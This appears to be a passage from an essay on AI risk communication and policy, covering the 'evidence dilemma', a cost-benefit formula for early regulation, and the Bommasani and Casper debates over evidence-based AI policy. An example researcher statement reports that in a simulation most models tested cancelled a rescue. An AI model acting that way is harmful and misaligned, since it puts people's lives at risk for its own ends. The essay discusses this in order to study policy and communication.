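Advocates are most tempted to overstate evidence when they think governments will not act on anything less than proof. People disagree about whether governments should require proof. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". Early rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late to prevent serious harm.

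The dilemma can be put in a formula. Let *p* be the probability that some danger is real, and *q* the probability that a real danger does its damage before the evidence becomes conclusive. Let *L* be the loss that early rules would prevent and *C* the cost of rules that turn out to be unnecessary. Ignoring the cost of the rules where they are needed, acting early is better when

$$p\,q\,L > (1-p)\,C$$

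If *p* is 10%, a number made up for illustration, and *q* is 50%, early rules are worthwhile when the loss is more than 18 times their cost. If *q* is 1%, the loss has to be more than 900 times their cost. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree about regulation because they expect different amounts of warning. Someone who thinks, like Yann LeCun, that AI will improve gradually will choose a low *q* and can reasonably ask for more evidence first, while someone who expects a sudden jump in abilities can't wait for that evidence.

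July's attack on Hugging Face was a visible warning before any catastrophe, as people with a low *q* would predict. But nobody knows whether a more capable system would also give warning so early. Extinction-scale losses can outweigh the cost of almost any rule even when *p* is tiny, so people who doubt that anyone can estimate *p* can't use the formula to decide whether a rule is worthwhile.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, that evidence should inform policy and that policy should produce more evidence. They say governments could encourage companies to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. They don't ask governments to wait until scientists agree.

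Some people ask for delay by calling for more evidence, which worries Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Their paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares recent calls for stronger evidence about AI with the demands for proof that the tobacco industry made in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry made in the 1980s to put off regulation. A high standard of proof also favours action on harms that have already happened, because researchers can document them more easily than unprecedented ones. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to publish.

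The comparison with tobacco has limits. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was disputing facts about people who had already died. No one has comparable data on losing control of AI, so a person who asks for more evidence may be stalling, but may also be asking because there is little.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, most of them ways to find out more about AI and its risks, so their programme overlaps a good deal with Bommasani's. Both groups would make companies reveal more to outsiders. The main difference is that Bommasani's group wants to avoid rules that don't match the evidence, while Casper's fears that governments will treat missing evidence as a reason to do nothing. A legislator who can't choose between them could start with disclosure and testing, which both would support.

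The evidence dilemma gives campaigners an honest alternative to exaggeration. They can admit that nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe, then explain why waiting for proof could be a mistake. This argument is harder to fit into a title than "murder", but opponents can't refute it by pointing out that the evidence is incomplete, because the campaigners have already said so.

### Keeping findings and recommendations apart

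Schneider proposed ways out of his bind. He urged scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while what to do is a choice about values. He said that scientists who give a probability should explain whether it is objective or subjective and what it is based on. He also recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing pieces ranging from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the soundbite could look up the caveats.

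The advice about probabilities matters more for AI than it did for the climate. A researcher might say: "In a simulation, most of the models tested cancelled a rescue. I think more capable models could do something like that outside a simulation, and I'd put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, which is my judgement, not a measurement. I want governments to require testing before release." A listener can accept the finding, doubt the 10% and still support the testing. If the researcher had said only that AI is willing to kill and must be stopped, the listener would have had to accept or reject everything together.

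A speaker can also say what role she is speaking in. Van Sebille and colleagues drew on existing guidance that scientists should make clear whether they are speaking as individual scientists, as citizens or for a scientific community. Making this clear is useful in AI safety, where the same person may run experiments, advise a campaign and sign open letters.

The researcher's statement above takes only about 25 seconds. But it requires her to stop implying that her policy follows from the science alone, and some campaigners will think that too much to give up in an emergency. Short clips are the hardest case, because an editor can keep the simulated death and cut the words "in a simulation". Speakers can make the qualification harder to remove by putting it in the same sentence as the claim.
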